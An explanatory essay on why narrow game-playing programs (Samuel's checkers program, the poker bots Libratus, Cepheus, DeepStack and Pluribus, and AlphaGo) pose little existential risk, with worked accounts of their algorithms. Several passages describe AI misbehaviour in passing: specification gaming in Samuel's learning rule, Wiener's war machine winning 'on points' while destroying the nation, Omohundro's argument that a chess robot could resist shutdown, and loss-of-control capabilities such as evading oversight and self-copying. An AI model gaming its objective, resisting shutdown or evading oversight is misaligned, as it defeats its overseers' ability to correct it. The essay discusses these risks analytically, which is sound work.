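# Why narrow game-playing AI is regarded as low risk compared with general systems

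## What is the argument that game-playing programs pose little existential threat?

Game-playing programs choose moves in games such as checkers, chess, Go and poker, and they now play most of the classic games better than any person. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat one of the world's strongest professionals in 2016. Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals the following year. Hardly anyone thinks that either program could have threatened humanity, though many researchers take that possibility seriously for AI systems that write software, operate computers and hold conversations. People usually explain the difference by saying that the makers of game programs understand how the programs work, and that the programs can do nothing except play. Skill cannot explain it, since both programs were better at their games than any human.

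*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to produce, defines narrow AI as AI designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. A narrow system performs well only on those tasks, whereas a general-purpose system performs well across many different tasks, including some for which nobody specifically trained it. The boundary between the two is blurred, although a checkers program is clearly narrow. For example, the report counts models that predict the structures of many classes of biological molecule as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to related problems.

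An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed millions would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues restrict their version of this definition to general-purpose systems, which suits their subject but would exclude chess programs from the present question whatever they did. Loss of control might do little damage, and it is only one route to an existential catastrophe, since people could also do enormous damage with an AI system that obeys them. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and some think extinction through loss of control is implausible even for general systems.

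### Two separate arguments

The argument from transparency is that the people who wrote a game-playing program know what each component is for and how the components fit together, so they can foresee what the whole program will do. The program will therefore not surprise them, and they would hardly have switched it on if they expected a disaster.

Transparency here means how well people understand a system at three levels: its design, what its trained parts have learned, and how it will behave. The argument draws a conclusion about behaviour from a premise about design, and this inference is its weak point because it may not hold.

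The argument from scope is that a game program can do little harm because its scope, meaning everything it can observe, represent and act on, is limited to a game. It receives positions and returns legal moves. No series of legal moves in checkers injures anybody, so the worst a checkers program can do is play oddly, even if the calculation behind its moves is strange and its makers can't explain it.

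The arguments from transparency and from limited scope can each hold when the other fails. A checkers program made of millions of numbers that no one could interpret would not be transparent, but it would be just as harmless as one that people understood. A fifty-line program that opens the gates of a dam whenever the water passes a certain mark is transparent, because its engineers can predict every action it will take. But its scope includes a valley full of people, and if they are safe, it is because somebody understood the rule and checked it.

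A limit on what a game-playing program can affect protects people even when nobody is monitoring it. Understanding the program protects them only if someone examines it, recognizes the problem in time and acts. The limit can still fail, because the program may be able to affect more than its makers think: it runs on a computer, and computers are usually connected to other things.

### Samuel's checkers program

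The first public dispute over this question, in 1960, was about a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM. In 1955 he finished a version that could learn, and he showed it on American television in February 1956. He published a full account of the method in July 1959.

As Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described it, the program chose its moves by search, which means computing ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing one. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, gave each position it reached a score, and then worked backwards, on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum:

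score = piece advantage + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

Each t is a number that measures a feature of the position, such as control of the centre or the exposure of a piece, and each w is a weight that sets how much the feature counts. Samuel listed 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. He did not supply the weights, and described the features as ones whose "correct signs and relative weights are unknown and unspecified".

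To find the weights, the program played against itself, an early case of what researchers now call self-play. One player, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. On each turn Alpha compared the score it had recorded for the position one turn earlier with the score that search now produced. The newer figure rested on a view further into the game, so Samuel treated it as the better informed of the two. A rise suggested that the features in Alpha's favour had deserved more weight than they got, and a fall suggested the opposite. For every feature the program kept a running figure C, between −1 and 1, and updated it like this:

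new C = old C + (s − old C) / N

Here s is 1 if the feature's contribution had the same sign as the change in score and −1 if it had the opposite sign. N starts at 16 and rises with use to a maximum of 256, so that early evidence doesn't change C too sharply and recent evidence always has some effect. The program gave the feature with the largest C the maximum weight and gave the others proportionally smaller weights. If C became negative, the program reversed the feature's sign. A feature that repeatedly ranked last went to the back of the reserve list, and another took its place. When Alpha won a game, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost a set number of games, usually three, the program set its leading weight to zero, a crude way to get it out of a dead end.

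Samuel's checkers program learned, though untidily. Over a first series of 28 games, its play improved from extremely poor to what Samuel reported as better than average, and good amateurs along the way called it "tricky but beatable". At least 20 different features held the top weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel's main result was that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who had programmed it. That was a more modest feat than it sounded to the public. After those 28 games, the program still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes the program as a milestone that never lived up to its billing.

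### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, he used the checkers program against the argument from transparency. *Science* printed the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener wanted his audience to reject entirely the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that a machine must therefore always remain open to human correction.

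Wiener's first piece of evidence was that learning machines could beat their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. People who had played against them reported originality in the machines' tactics and even in their weighting of strategy. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of the man who made them.

Wiener then made a point about time that applies even to machines with no intelligence, though I. J. Good and others later overshadowed it with talk of machine intelligence. He granted that people can in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but that understanding may come too late to help. A driver who sees the wall only after hitting it understands the situation accurately but gains nothing from it. Wiener also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound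 but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to an operator who cannot tell when to press it.

Wiener ended by extending his argument from checkers to nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would kill the people doing the training. Its makers would have to use a war game with rules for scoring a victory. If those rules didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but destroyed the nation.

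Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and outputs only what people have put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seemed to show were the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that followed from them by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that to think otherwise is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion too.

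Samuel was right about where the program's objective came from. Its scoring gave credit for having more pieces than the opponent, and he had fixed the sign of that term by hand. As he pointed out, if he had reversed the sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. All further learning would then have made it better at losing them, and the weight-adjusting procedure could not have led it to prefer ordinary checkers. Samuel also kept control of the program. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. Samuel could freeze the learning, return the program to an earlier state, or stop the machine, and he had time to think because the program took about 30 seconds per move. By this standard, Wiener overstated his case when he wrote of an escape.

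Wiener was right about foresight. Samuel supplied the features and the rule for adjusting their weights, but he could not have written down the resulting weights beforehand. His command of the design also did not always extend to how the program ran. Samuel described early versions that oscillated, like an electrical circuit with a delay in its feedback loop, and a programming error that disabled the transfer of weights from Alpha to Beta for part of his second series of tests. One of his footnotes describes a more telling problem. The learning rule rewarded agreement between earlier and later scores, so a program could achieve perfect agreement by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. This would be specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of an objective in a way its designers did not intend. Samuel prevented it by forcing the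 piece-advantage term into the score. His understanding protected him in this case, but only because he had looked for that particular fault.

The slogan that nothing comes out which has not been put in also proves less than Samuel needed. In Wiener's war game, the machine does exactly what its makers told it to do, but they told it to do the wrong thing. Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc*, with a preface dated 1963, defines a learning system as one that adjusts how it turns inputs into outputs to do better by some criterion of merit. Under that definition, Samuel can be right that people supply the criterion, and Wiener can be right that the same machine finds ways to satisfy it that they have not foreseen. Give-away checkers is a small, harmless example, since one wrong sign would have produced a program that steadily improved at the wrong game.

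Samuel never came to share Wiener's view. In comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) called the later Wiener's preoccupation with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified, though he conceded that computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information. He objected to people who blamed the computer "for man's failings". Wiener might have accepted that phrase, since in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* he agreed that there was a danger of computers getting the upper hand and attributed it to people's intellectual laziness. The two men were partly arguing about blame, which doesn't help anyone judge whether a catastrophe could happen.

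The checkers program was harmless because its scope was narrow. Opponents entered their moves with switches or punched cards, and the machine reported its own moves on console lights and a printer. Even if Wiener had been right on every point about control, the result would have been some unexpected checkers moves. His example becomes frightening only when he has the machine control missiles instead of a printer.

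### What a catastrophe would take

Samuel made his program narrow by choice. At the start of his paper, he distinguished two approaches to machine learning. The first was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which should eventually lead to general-purpose learning machines but looked a long way off. The second, which he chose, was to build a highly organised system that could learn only certain specific things. This was far more efficient, but someone had to reprogram the system for every new application. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) thought that the important machine would come from a different line of work. He suggested that the main problem was perhaps to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, "totally unable to play draughts". He expected that getting from the lizard to a baby, and then to a baby Newton, would be a matter of expense.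 People could then educate the baby Newton and set it to designing a better machine.

Good's lizard is a useful corrective to the idea that beating people at a hard game brings a program part of the way to endangering them. To cause an existential catastrophe by its own actions, a system would plausibly need four things:

1. Broad competence, enough to get past many different obstacles, including people who are trying to stop it.
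2. A world model, that is, an internal representation of how its surroundings change, including in response to its own actions, and one that covers the world in which people live.
3. Means of acting on that world, whether through machinery, computer networks, money or other people.
4. A reason to act, in the sense of an objective or an instruction that harmful actions would serve.

Bengio and colleagues give a similar account of loss of control. They name three factors: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The capabilities include planning around obstacles, predicting what people believe, evading oversight and making working copies of itself, all of which require both competence and a broad world model. For the environment, they consider how critical the surrounding systems are, how the AI system can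 affect the world, and what it has permission to do. A system with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The propensity need not involve malice or anything like a will, so it could exist even if Samuel is right that machines have no will. Someone might instruct a system to undermine human control, or its training might leave it with an objective that its makers did not intend. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a robot built only to play chess could have reason to resist being switched off.

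Samuel's checkers program met none of the conditions for posing an existential threat. It was competent at only one game, and only at parts of that game. It had a kind of world model, which it needed to compute the results of moves, but the model covered only the board's 32 squares, not the machine room or the person at the console. It could act only through lights and a printer. Its objective was a score that nothing outside the board could raise.

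Wiener's war machine is a harder case for this argument. It is as narrow as a checkers program and need not represent cities or the people in them. But it has a reason to act, which is to score points, and people have given it the means by connecting its moves to real weapons. The four conditions describe a system that has to work out for itself how to cause a catastrophe. When people have already supplied most of the means, a system needs much less competence to cause one, and it matters little that it was designed only to play a game.

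## How does a poker bot work, and what do its makers understand?

Both players in checkers can see the whole board, but each poker player holds cards that the opponent can't see, so the kind of search that Samuel used doesn't work. The makers of four strong poker programs have published detailed accounts of what they did instead. Cepheus and DeepStack came mainly from the University of Alberta. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus and later Pluribus.

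All four programs play Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five public cards then appear, first three together and then two more one at a time. Players bet before any public cards appear and again after each of the three deals, for four rounds in total. A player can fold and give up the pot, call and match the last bet, or raise it. In the two-player game, one player must bet a small blind before the cards are dealt, and the other must bet a big blind, which is twice as much. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin.

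### Hidden information and equilibrium

A chess player who takes over an unfinished game can find the best move from the position alone, but a poker player also has to consider how the opponent would have played hands that were never dealt. This is because the right response to a bet depends on which hands the opponent would bet with.

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show how ordinary search fails in poker. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and assumes that the opponent will play rock, paper and scissors equally often. All three of its moves then score zero, so always playing rock looks as good as any other choice. But an opponent who notices can switch to paper and win every round, so the score for rock was correct only while the opponent didn't react to it.

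A poker program needs a strategy, which is a rule that gives a probability for every legal action at every decision point. A decision point consists of what the player to move knows, namely their own cards, the public cards and the bets so far. A player with two queens must use the same probabilities whether the opponent holds aces or a weak hand, because the player cannot tell the two situations apart. Two-player limit hold'em, in which bets have fixed sizes, has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. The no-limit game, in which a player can bet any number of chips up to their whole stack, has about 10¹⁶¹.

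A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins exactly what the other loses, anyone who plays an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average against any opponent, provided that the players take turns in the better seat. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move with equal probability, which never wins anything on average. In poker, however, opponents can make many kinds of mistakes that lose chips to an equilibrium strategy.

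The exploitability of a strategy is how much worse it does, on average, than an equilibrium strategy when each faces the opponent best able to beat it. Someone who always plays rock for a dollar a round has an exploitability of one dollar, because paper wins every time. Someone who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each has an exploitability of 25 cents, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them. Exploitability accounts for every possible opponent, which no number of test matches can do.

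### Regret matching

Poker programs find their strategies through a simple rule, regret matching. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, work through it with rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round. A player chooses rock, the opponent chooses paper, and the player loses a dollar. The regret for each move is what it would have earned minus what the player's actual move earned:

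- rock: −1 − (−1) = 0
- paper: 0 − (−1) = 1
- scissors: 1 − (−1) = 2

The player adds up the regrets over all rounds so far and chooses each move in proportion to its total, counting negative totals as zero:

probability of a move = its positive regret / sum of all positive regrets

If no move has positive regret, the player picks at random. After this round, the rule gives rock a probability of 0, paper 1/3 and scissors 2/3. Suppose the player then chooses scissors and loses to rock. The new regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors, which brings the totals to 1, 3 and 2. The next strategy is rock 1/6, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/3.

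This is a poor way to play against a person who knows the rule, because that person can do the same calculations and exploit whichever move the player currently favours. It works much better as a way to prepare. A program plays both sides, updates both by the rule for a great many rounds, and keeps a running average of each side's strategies. The strategies swing erratically from round to round, but their averages settle.

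Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues state the theorem behind this in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Suppose that after many games each player's average regret is below a small number ε. This means that neither player could have earned as much as ε more per game by sticking to the single best strategy against everything the other did. In a zero-sum game the players' earnings cancel out, so if each average strategy met the opponent best able to beat it, those two opponents together would win less than 2ε per game. As ε shrinks, neither average strategy leaves much to exploit, and the pair approaches a Nash equilibrium. The argument requires a two-player zero-sum game.

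### From one decision to a whole hand

A hand of poker involves a chain of decisions, and a good result may come from the first or the fourth. Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, keeps a separate table of regrets at every decision point and applies regret matching to each of them. After each simulated game, the program updates the regret for an action by adding:

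(chance of reaching this point) × (value of always taking this action here − value of the current strategy here)

The method is called "counterfactual" because it calculates the chance of reaching a point in the game as if the player had steered towards it, while still counting the luck of the cards and the opponent's choices. It therefore gives little weight to situations that the opponent rarely allows, but does not discount situations because the player's current strategy avoids them.

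Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game can't exceed the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points. A program can therefore work on each point by itself and still improve the whole strategy. They also proved a limit on the average regret after T games:

average regret ≤ D × N × √A / √T

D is the gap between the best and worst possible payoff, N is the player's number of decision points, and A is the largest number of actions available at any of them. Playing four times as many games halves the limit. This general limit is very loose when there are millions of decision points, and researchers measure exploitability directly where they can.

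### Bluffing without a theory of the opponent

The right amount of bluffing in poker follows from arithmetic, even though bluffing looks like the most human part of the game because a person who bluffs usually has some idea of what the opponent believes. In Kuhn poker, a toy game that Neller and Lanctot use as their example, two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one card from a three-card deck numbered 1, 2 and 3. They can then pass or bet one more chip, and if both bet, the higher card wins.

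Suppose player 1 holds the 2 and passes, and player 2 bets. Player 2 is as likely to hold the 1 as the 3. Compared with giving up, a call gains player 1 three chips against the 1 and costs one chip against the 3. Player 2 will always bet the 3, and bets the 1 as a bluff with some probability b. Calling and giving up are then equally good for player 1 when

3 × b = 1, so b = 1/3

If player 2 bluffs a third of the time, player 1 has nothing to exploit. If player 2 bluffs less often, player 1 should fold every time, and player 2 wins fewer chips with the 3. If player 2 bluffs more often, player 1 should call every time. A program that uses CFR doesn't need to be given this rate. When one side bluffs too much in self-play, the other side builds up regret for not calling and calls more often. The bluffs then begin to lose, and their probability falls.

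A poker bot's calculation uses the size of the pot, the size of the bet and the odds of each card, but nothing about nerves, reputation or what a particular person thinks. Pluribus, for example, first calculates how it would act with every hand it could hold in the current situation, so that its bet doesn't reveal its cards, and then takes the action for the hand it has. A poker bot can therefore bluff world-class professionals without predicting what people believe. Predicting beliefs is one of the capabilities that Bengio and colleagues link to loss of control.

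### Libratus

Libratus plays two-player no-limit hold'em, a game so large that no computer could visit every decision point. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes three modules that together let Libratus play without doing so.

**The blueprint strategy.** Before the match, Libratus solved a smaller version of the game. This version included only some bet sizes, since a bet of $101 plays much like a bet of $100, and in the last two rounds it treated similar hands as identical. On the fourth round it sorted 2.4 billion possible combinations of cards into 1.25 million groups. Libratus then played this smaller game against itself using a form of CFR that samples hands, and for much of the computation it mostly skipped actions with very bad records, which made the process about three times faster. The result was a detailed strategy for the first two rounds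 and a rough one for the rest. According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), Libratus used the early part as a lookup table, which took millions of core hours and terabytes of memory to calculate. (A core hour is one processor core running for one hour.)

When a hand reached the third round, Libratus stopped following the blueprint and used a subgame solver to calculate a finer strategy for the rest of the hand, without grouping cards. Earlier programs did this by assuming that the opponent would also follow the blueprint, so an opponent could exploit them by deviating from it. Libratus mostly used a safer method. For each hand the opponent might hold, it estimated what that hand would earn under the blueprint, then solved an altered game in which the opponent could either take that sum and leave or play on. A strategy that does well in this altered game can't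 offer the opponent much more than the blueprint did, whatever the opponent holds. Brown and Sandholm proved that if no estimate is off by more than Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in those subgames. If the opponent bet an amount that the solution didn't cover, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that amount included.

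**The self-improver.** In the first two rounds, Libratus usually rounded an unfamiliar bet to the nearest size in its blueprint, which left small gaps in its strategy. Each night of the match, the self-improver chose three first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint. It calculated responses to them and added those that were ready by morning. The program therefore made repairs where the professionals had been looking for weak spots. Its new responses were meant to hold up against any opponent, and the self-improver didn't build a profile of anyone's mistakes.

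Brown and Sandholm could properly test the subgame solver only on smaller kinds of poker, where they could compute exploitability exactly. In one such game, where the opponent could use a bet size missing from the program's plan, solving the hand again cut exploitability from 1,465 mbb to 119. In another, the older, unsafe method raised exploitability from 41 mbb to 397, while the safe method lowered it to 10. But in a third game the unsafe method did better than the safe one. Libratus used the unsafe method once per hand, on first reaching the third round, because it needed less preparation and often worked well, so the proof for the safe method doesn't cover the whole program.

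*Science AMA Series* (Sandholm and Brown, 2017), a question session on Reddit, lists what Libratus takes as input: its own cards, the public cards in the order they appeared, and the bets in the current hand. It doesn't use the opponent's expression or timing, and it ignores the opponent's cards even when they are revealed at the end of a hand. The self-improver also uses a record of the bet sizes that opponents chose during the day. On each turn, Libratus can fold, check or call, or bet a whole number of dollars, up to the $20,000 in chips that each player starts a hand with.

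Libratus's scope in play does not include people, bank accounts or computers. Its methods are more general. Brown and Sandholm developed them without poker expertise and listed cybersecurity and military applications among the possible uses. But to apply the methods to a new field, somebody has to model that field with definite actions and payoffs, which Brown and Sandholm called the major challenge.

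In January 2017, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the two-player game, played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days. They shared a $200,000 prize pool that rewarded better performance. Libratus finished about $1.8 million ahead in chips, with blinds of $50 and $100, which comes to about $15, or 0.15 of a big blind, per hand. Brown and Sandholm report the margin as 147 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand, almost three times what professionals call sizeable. They report a p-value of 0.0002, which means that luck alone would very rarely produce so large a win. The calculation treats the hands as independent, which is only roughly true because both sides adapted during the match.

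The blueprint alone would probably not have won like this. Against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, it lost by 8 mbb per hand with a margin of error of 15, so the two were about level. With the subgame solver, Libratus won by 63 mbb per hand. Much of its strength came from strategies it computed during the hand, so no person could have reviewed them before it used them. Wiener's point about time applies here, although the only loss from reacting too late was some chips.

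### Cepheus, DeepStack and Pluribus

Cepheus plays limit hold'em, which is small enough to solve without leaving out bet sizes or grouping hands. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) ran an improved form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) on 200 machines for 68.5 days. They then computed the result's exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent would win from it, as 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. If that opponent played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, it would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after those 61 million hands. They therefore call the game "essentially solved".

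The usual proof applies to the average strategy. But when Bowling and colleagues measured both the average and the final strategy, the final one was less exploitable, so they used that instead.

Cepheus also gave its makers a way to check how well match results reveal a program's weaknesses. Hyperborean 2009, an earlier Alberta program, lost to Cepheus by only 19 mbb per hand, but the opponent best able to beat it would have won 441, more than twenty times as much. A program can therefore look nearly perfect against a nearly perfect player and still have a large weakness. This weakens the evidence from Libratus's match, because four strong professionals may not find in 20 days a weakness that an ideal opponent would exploit immediately.

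DeepStack plays the same no-limit game as Libratus and relies on neural networks, which are layers of simple calculations whose many numerical weights come from training. It recalculates its strategy whenever it has to act, but looks only a few actions ahead and uses a network to estimate the value of every hand from there. The network bases its estimates on the size of the pot, the public cards and the probability of each hand for both players. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, trained the main network on 10 million random situations that they had already solved. They compare these estimates to human intuition, "a gut feeling" for what a hand is worth.

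They also proved a theorem. If the network's errors stay below ε and the program runs T rounds of CFR at each decision, then

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. To play at normal human speed, though, DeepStack considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything, and Moravčík and colleagues say plainly that this shortcut voids the guarantee. Nobody can compute exact exploitability for a no-limit game of this size, so they used a program that searches for weaknesses by looking a short way ahead. It could beat leading programs of the older type by more than 3,000 mbb per hand, four times what those programs would have lost by folding every hand. Against DeepStack it lost by over 350. That is good evidence, but a cleverer search might still find something.

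DeepStack beat 33 professionals by an average of 0.492 big blinds per hand over 44,852 hands. Brown and Sandholm object that these players were not specialists in the two-player game, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs. Brown and Sandholm had a competing program, but readers can check both criticisms.

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit hold'em, where the theory offers much weaker guarantees. A Nash equilibrium exists, but it no longer protects the player who uses it. Brown and Sandholm explain this with a game in which each player picks a place on a ring and tries to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different one and takes a place in it, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced. CFR still drives down regret with more players, but the resulting strategy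 need not be an equilibrium.

Brown and Sandholm therefore dropped the theoretical target and aimed to beat people. In one experiment, Pluribus played five professionals at a time for 10,000 hands and won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25 and a p-value of 0.028. In another, five copies of Pluribus shared a table with one professional and won 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. These results are the main evidence that Pluribus can beat professionals, and they are convincing but much less decisive than Libratus's. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who took no part in the work, said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that it had not been clear beforehand whether the two-player techniques would be enough.

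Pluribus was cheap to train despite the weaker theory behind it. Its blueprint took eight days on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, at a rental cost of about $144. Fortune (2019) reported 128,400 core hours, but 64 cores running for eight days come to about 12,300. Carnegie Mellon University puts the total for Libratus at around 15 million core hours.

### How transparent is each bot?

The four poker bots have similar designs, but their makers know very different amounts about how they will behave.

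| Bot | Design | What its trained parts have learned | How it will behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | Clear | A table of probabilities that people can look up | Worst-case average loss known |
| Libratus | Clear | A table for early rounds; later strategies appear only during play | Proof for part of the program; worst case unknown |
| DeepStack | Clear | Network weights that people can test but not easily read | No proof for the version that played; one search found no weakness |
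| Pluribus | Clear | A table for the first round; later strategies appear mostly during play | No guarantee with six players; match results only |

Every row has the same entry in the design column because the makers chose every component and published the methods. Brown and Sandholm withheld their code, since people play poker for money, but they released an outline of each major part.

Being able to look up what a program has learned is an advantage, but it doesn't explain why the program plays as it does. Visitors to the Cepheus website could inspect its strategy. The table shows that Cepheus, as dealer, almost never makes the last allowed raise in the first round, even with two aces, while some strong players do so with many hands, but it doesn't show why. Bowling and colleagues drew these lessons from the strategy with help from Bryce Paradis, a former professional. DeepStack's network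 has no such entries to look up, because none of the roughly 1.5 million weights between its inner layers, or any of its other weights, represents a poker situation. Its makers can still give it a hand they have solved by other means and compare the answers.

The best-known surprise came from Libratus, which had no neural network, although *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as having one. Professionals usually bet between half the pot and the whole pot. Libratus could bet up to 20 times the pot, and it used such overbets in situations where people never had. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way*, Brown recalled that the overbets were extremely effective and have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. Pluribus used the "donk bet", in which a player who ended one round by calling opens the next with a bet, far more often than professionals did. Poker players had long considered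 it a mistake. No one wrote a rule favouring either kind of bet. People supplied most of the bet sizes in Libratus's plan, much as Samuel supplied features for his checkers program, and self-play determined how often to use them.

Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus, could not have predicted a particular bet. The program chooses each action at random, using probabilities it has calculated, and it also shifted its bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand to make them harder for opponents to predict. The calculation that produces the probabilities is far too long for a person to follow. The makers of Cepheus can say how much their program could lose on average against a perfect opponent, but not what it will do on the next hand. Brown and Sandholm can't give that average for Libratus, but they knew before the match that no bet could put more than $20,000 in chips at stake.

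## How do AlphaGo and its successors choose a move?

Both players in Go can see the whole position, so a program can look ahead from it, as Samuel's did in checkers, but the size of the game makes this difficult. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, estimates the size of the resulting tree of positions at roughly 10³⁶⁰, more than 10²⁰⁰ times that of the tree for chess. Programs that scored Go positions with a weighted sum, as Samuel's did in checkers, played no better than weak amateurs.

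### From the board to the stone

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the two neural networks AlphaGo uses to avoid examining most of this tree. The policy network gives every legal move a probability, so the program can concentrate on the likely ones. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to follow every line of play to the end. Its estimate lies between −1, a certain loss, and 1, a certain win. AlphaGo resigns when the average evaluation of its best move falls below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

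The policy network receives the board as 48 grids of 19 by 19 numbers. Three of them mark each point as the player's, the opponent's or empty. Most of the others record facts that follow from the rules, such as how long ago a stone was played and how many empty points its group still touches. Two more record whether a move would succeed in a ladder, a capturing sequence that can run across the board. The value network gets one extra grid for the colour of the player to move. Each network has more than a dozen layers, most of which recalculate the numbers at each point from those at that point and its immediate neighbours. The policy network in the version that played AlphaGo's first professional opponent had about 3.9 million weights.

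AlphaGo then runs a large number of simulations from the current position. Programmers call this method Monte Carlo tree search, and other Go programs already used it. Each simulation has four steps:

1. **Selection.** The program follows moves down the tree it has built so far. At each position it takes the move with the highest score under the rule given below.
2. **Expansion.** At the edge of the tree, the program adds a new position if simulations have reached it often enough, about 40 times in AlphaGo. The policy network runs once on the new position, and the program stores the probabilities.
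3. **Evaluation.** The value network scores the position. Separately, a crude but fast set of rules plays the game out to the end, taking 2 microseconds per move where the policy network needs 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo gives the two results equal weight.
4. **Backup.** The program adds the result to its records for every move on the path.

The selection rule is

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of all simulations through the move so far, from the point of view of the player choosing it. P is the probability that the policy network gave the move. n is the number of simulations through this move, and N is the number through all the moves available from the same position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which is a bonus for moves that look promising but have been simulated few times. The bonus shrinks as n grows.

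Suppose c = 1 and the program has run 12 simulations from a position. Ten went through move A, which has an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.6. The other two went through move B, which has an average of 0.55 and a probability of 0.1.

A: 0.50 + 0.6 × √12 / 11 ≈ 0.69

B: 0.55 + 0.1 × √12 / 3 ≈ 0.67

The program explores A next, although B has done better so far. If the next two simulations through A both return 0.50, A's average stays the same but its bonus shrinks, so its score falls to 0.673. B's score has risen to 0.675 because N has grown, so the program then explores B. The policy network therefore has the most influence at the start, and the simulation results gradually outweigh it.

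When its time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations. A few unusual results are less likely to change this choice than a choice based on the highest average. If the search in the example stopped after 12 simulations, the program would play A. In matches, AlphaGo searched longer when the move with the most simulations was not the one with the highest average.

People can inspect every number in this procedure. Silver and colleagues published the details of one move from an informal game between AlphaGo and Fan Hui, the European champion. They reported the policy network's probabilities, the averages from the value network and from the fast playouts, each move's share of the simulations, and the continuation AlphaGo predicted. Fan Hui played a different reply, but said afterwards that he preferred the predicted one.

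### Human games, then self-play

AlphaGo's policy network first learned to imitate people. Its makers took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online server and adjusted the network's weights to make the moves people had played more probable. On positions held back for testing, the network predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result.

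A copy of this network then improved through self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training changed the weights according to

change in weights ∝ z × (the direction that makes the chosen move more probable)

where z is 1 if the player who made the move won the game and −1 if that player lost. The rule gives credit to every move in a won game, including the bad ones, but bad moves turn up more often in lost games, and training covered about 1.3 million games. The improved network beat the one that imitated people in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time.

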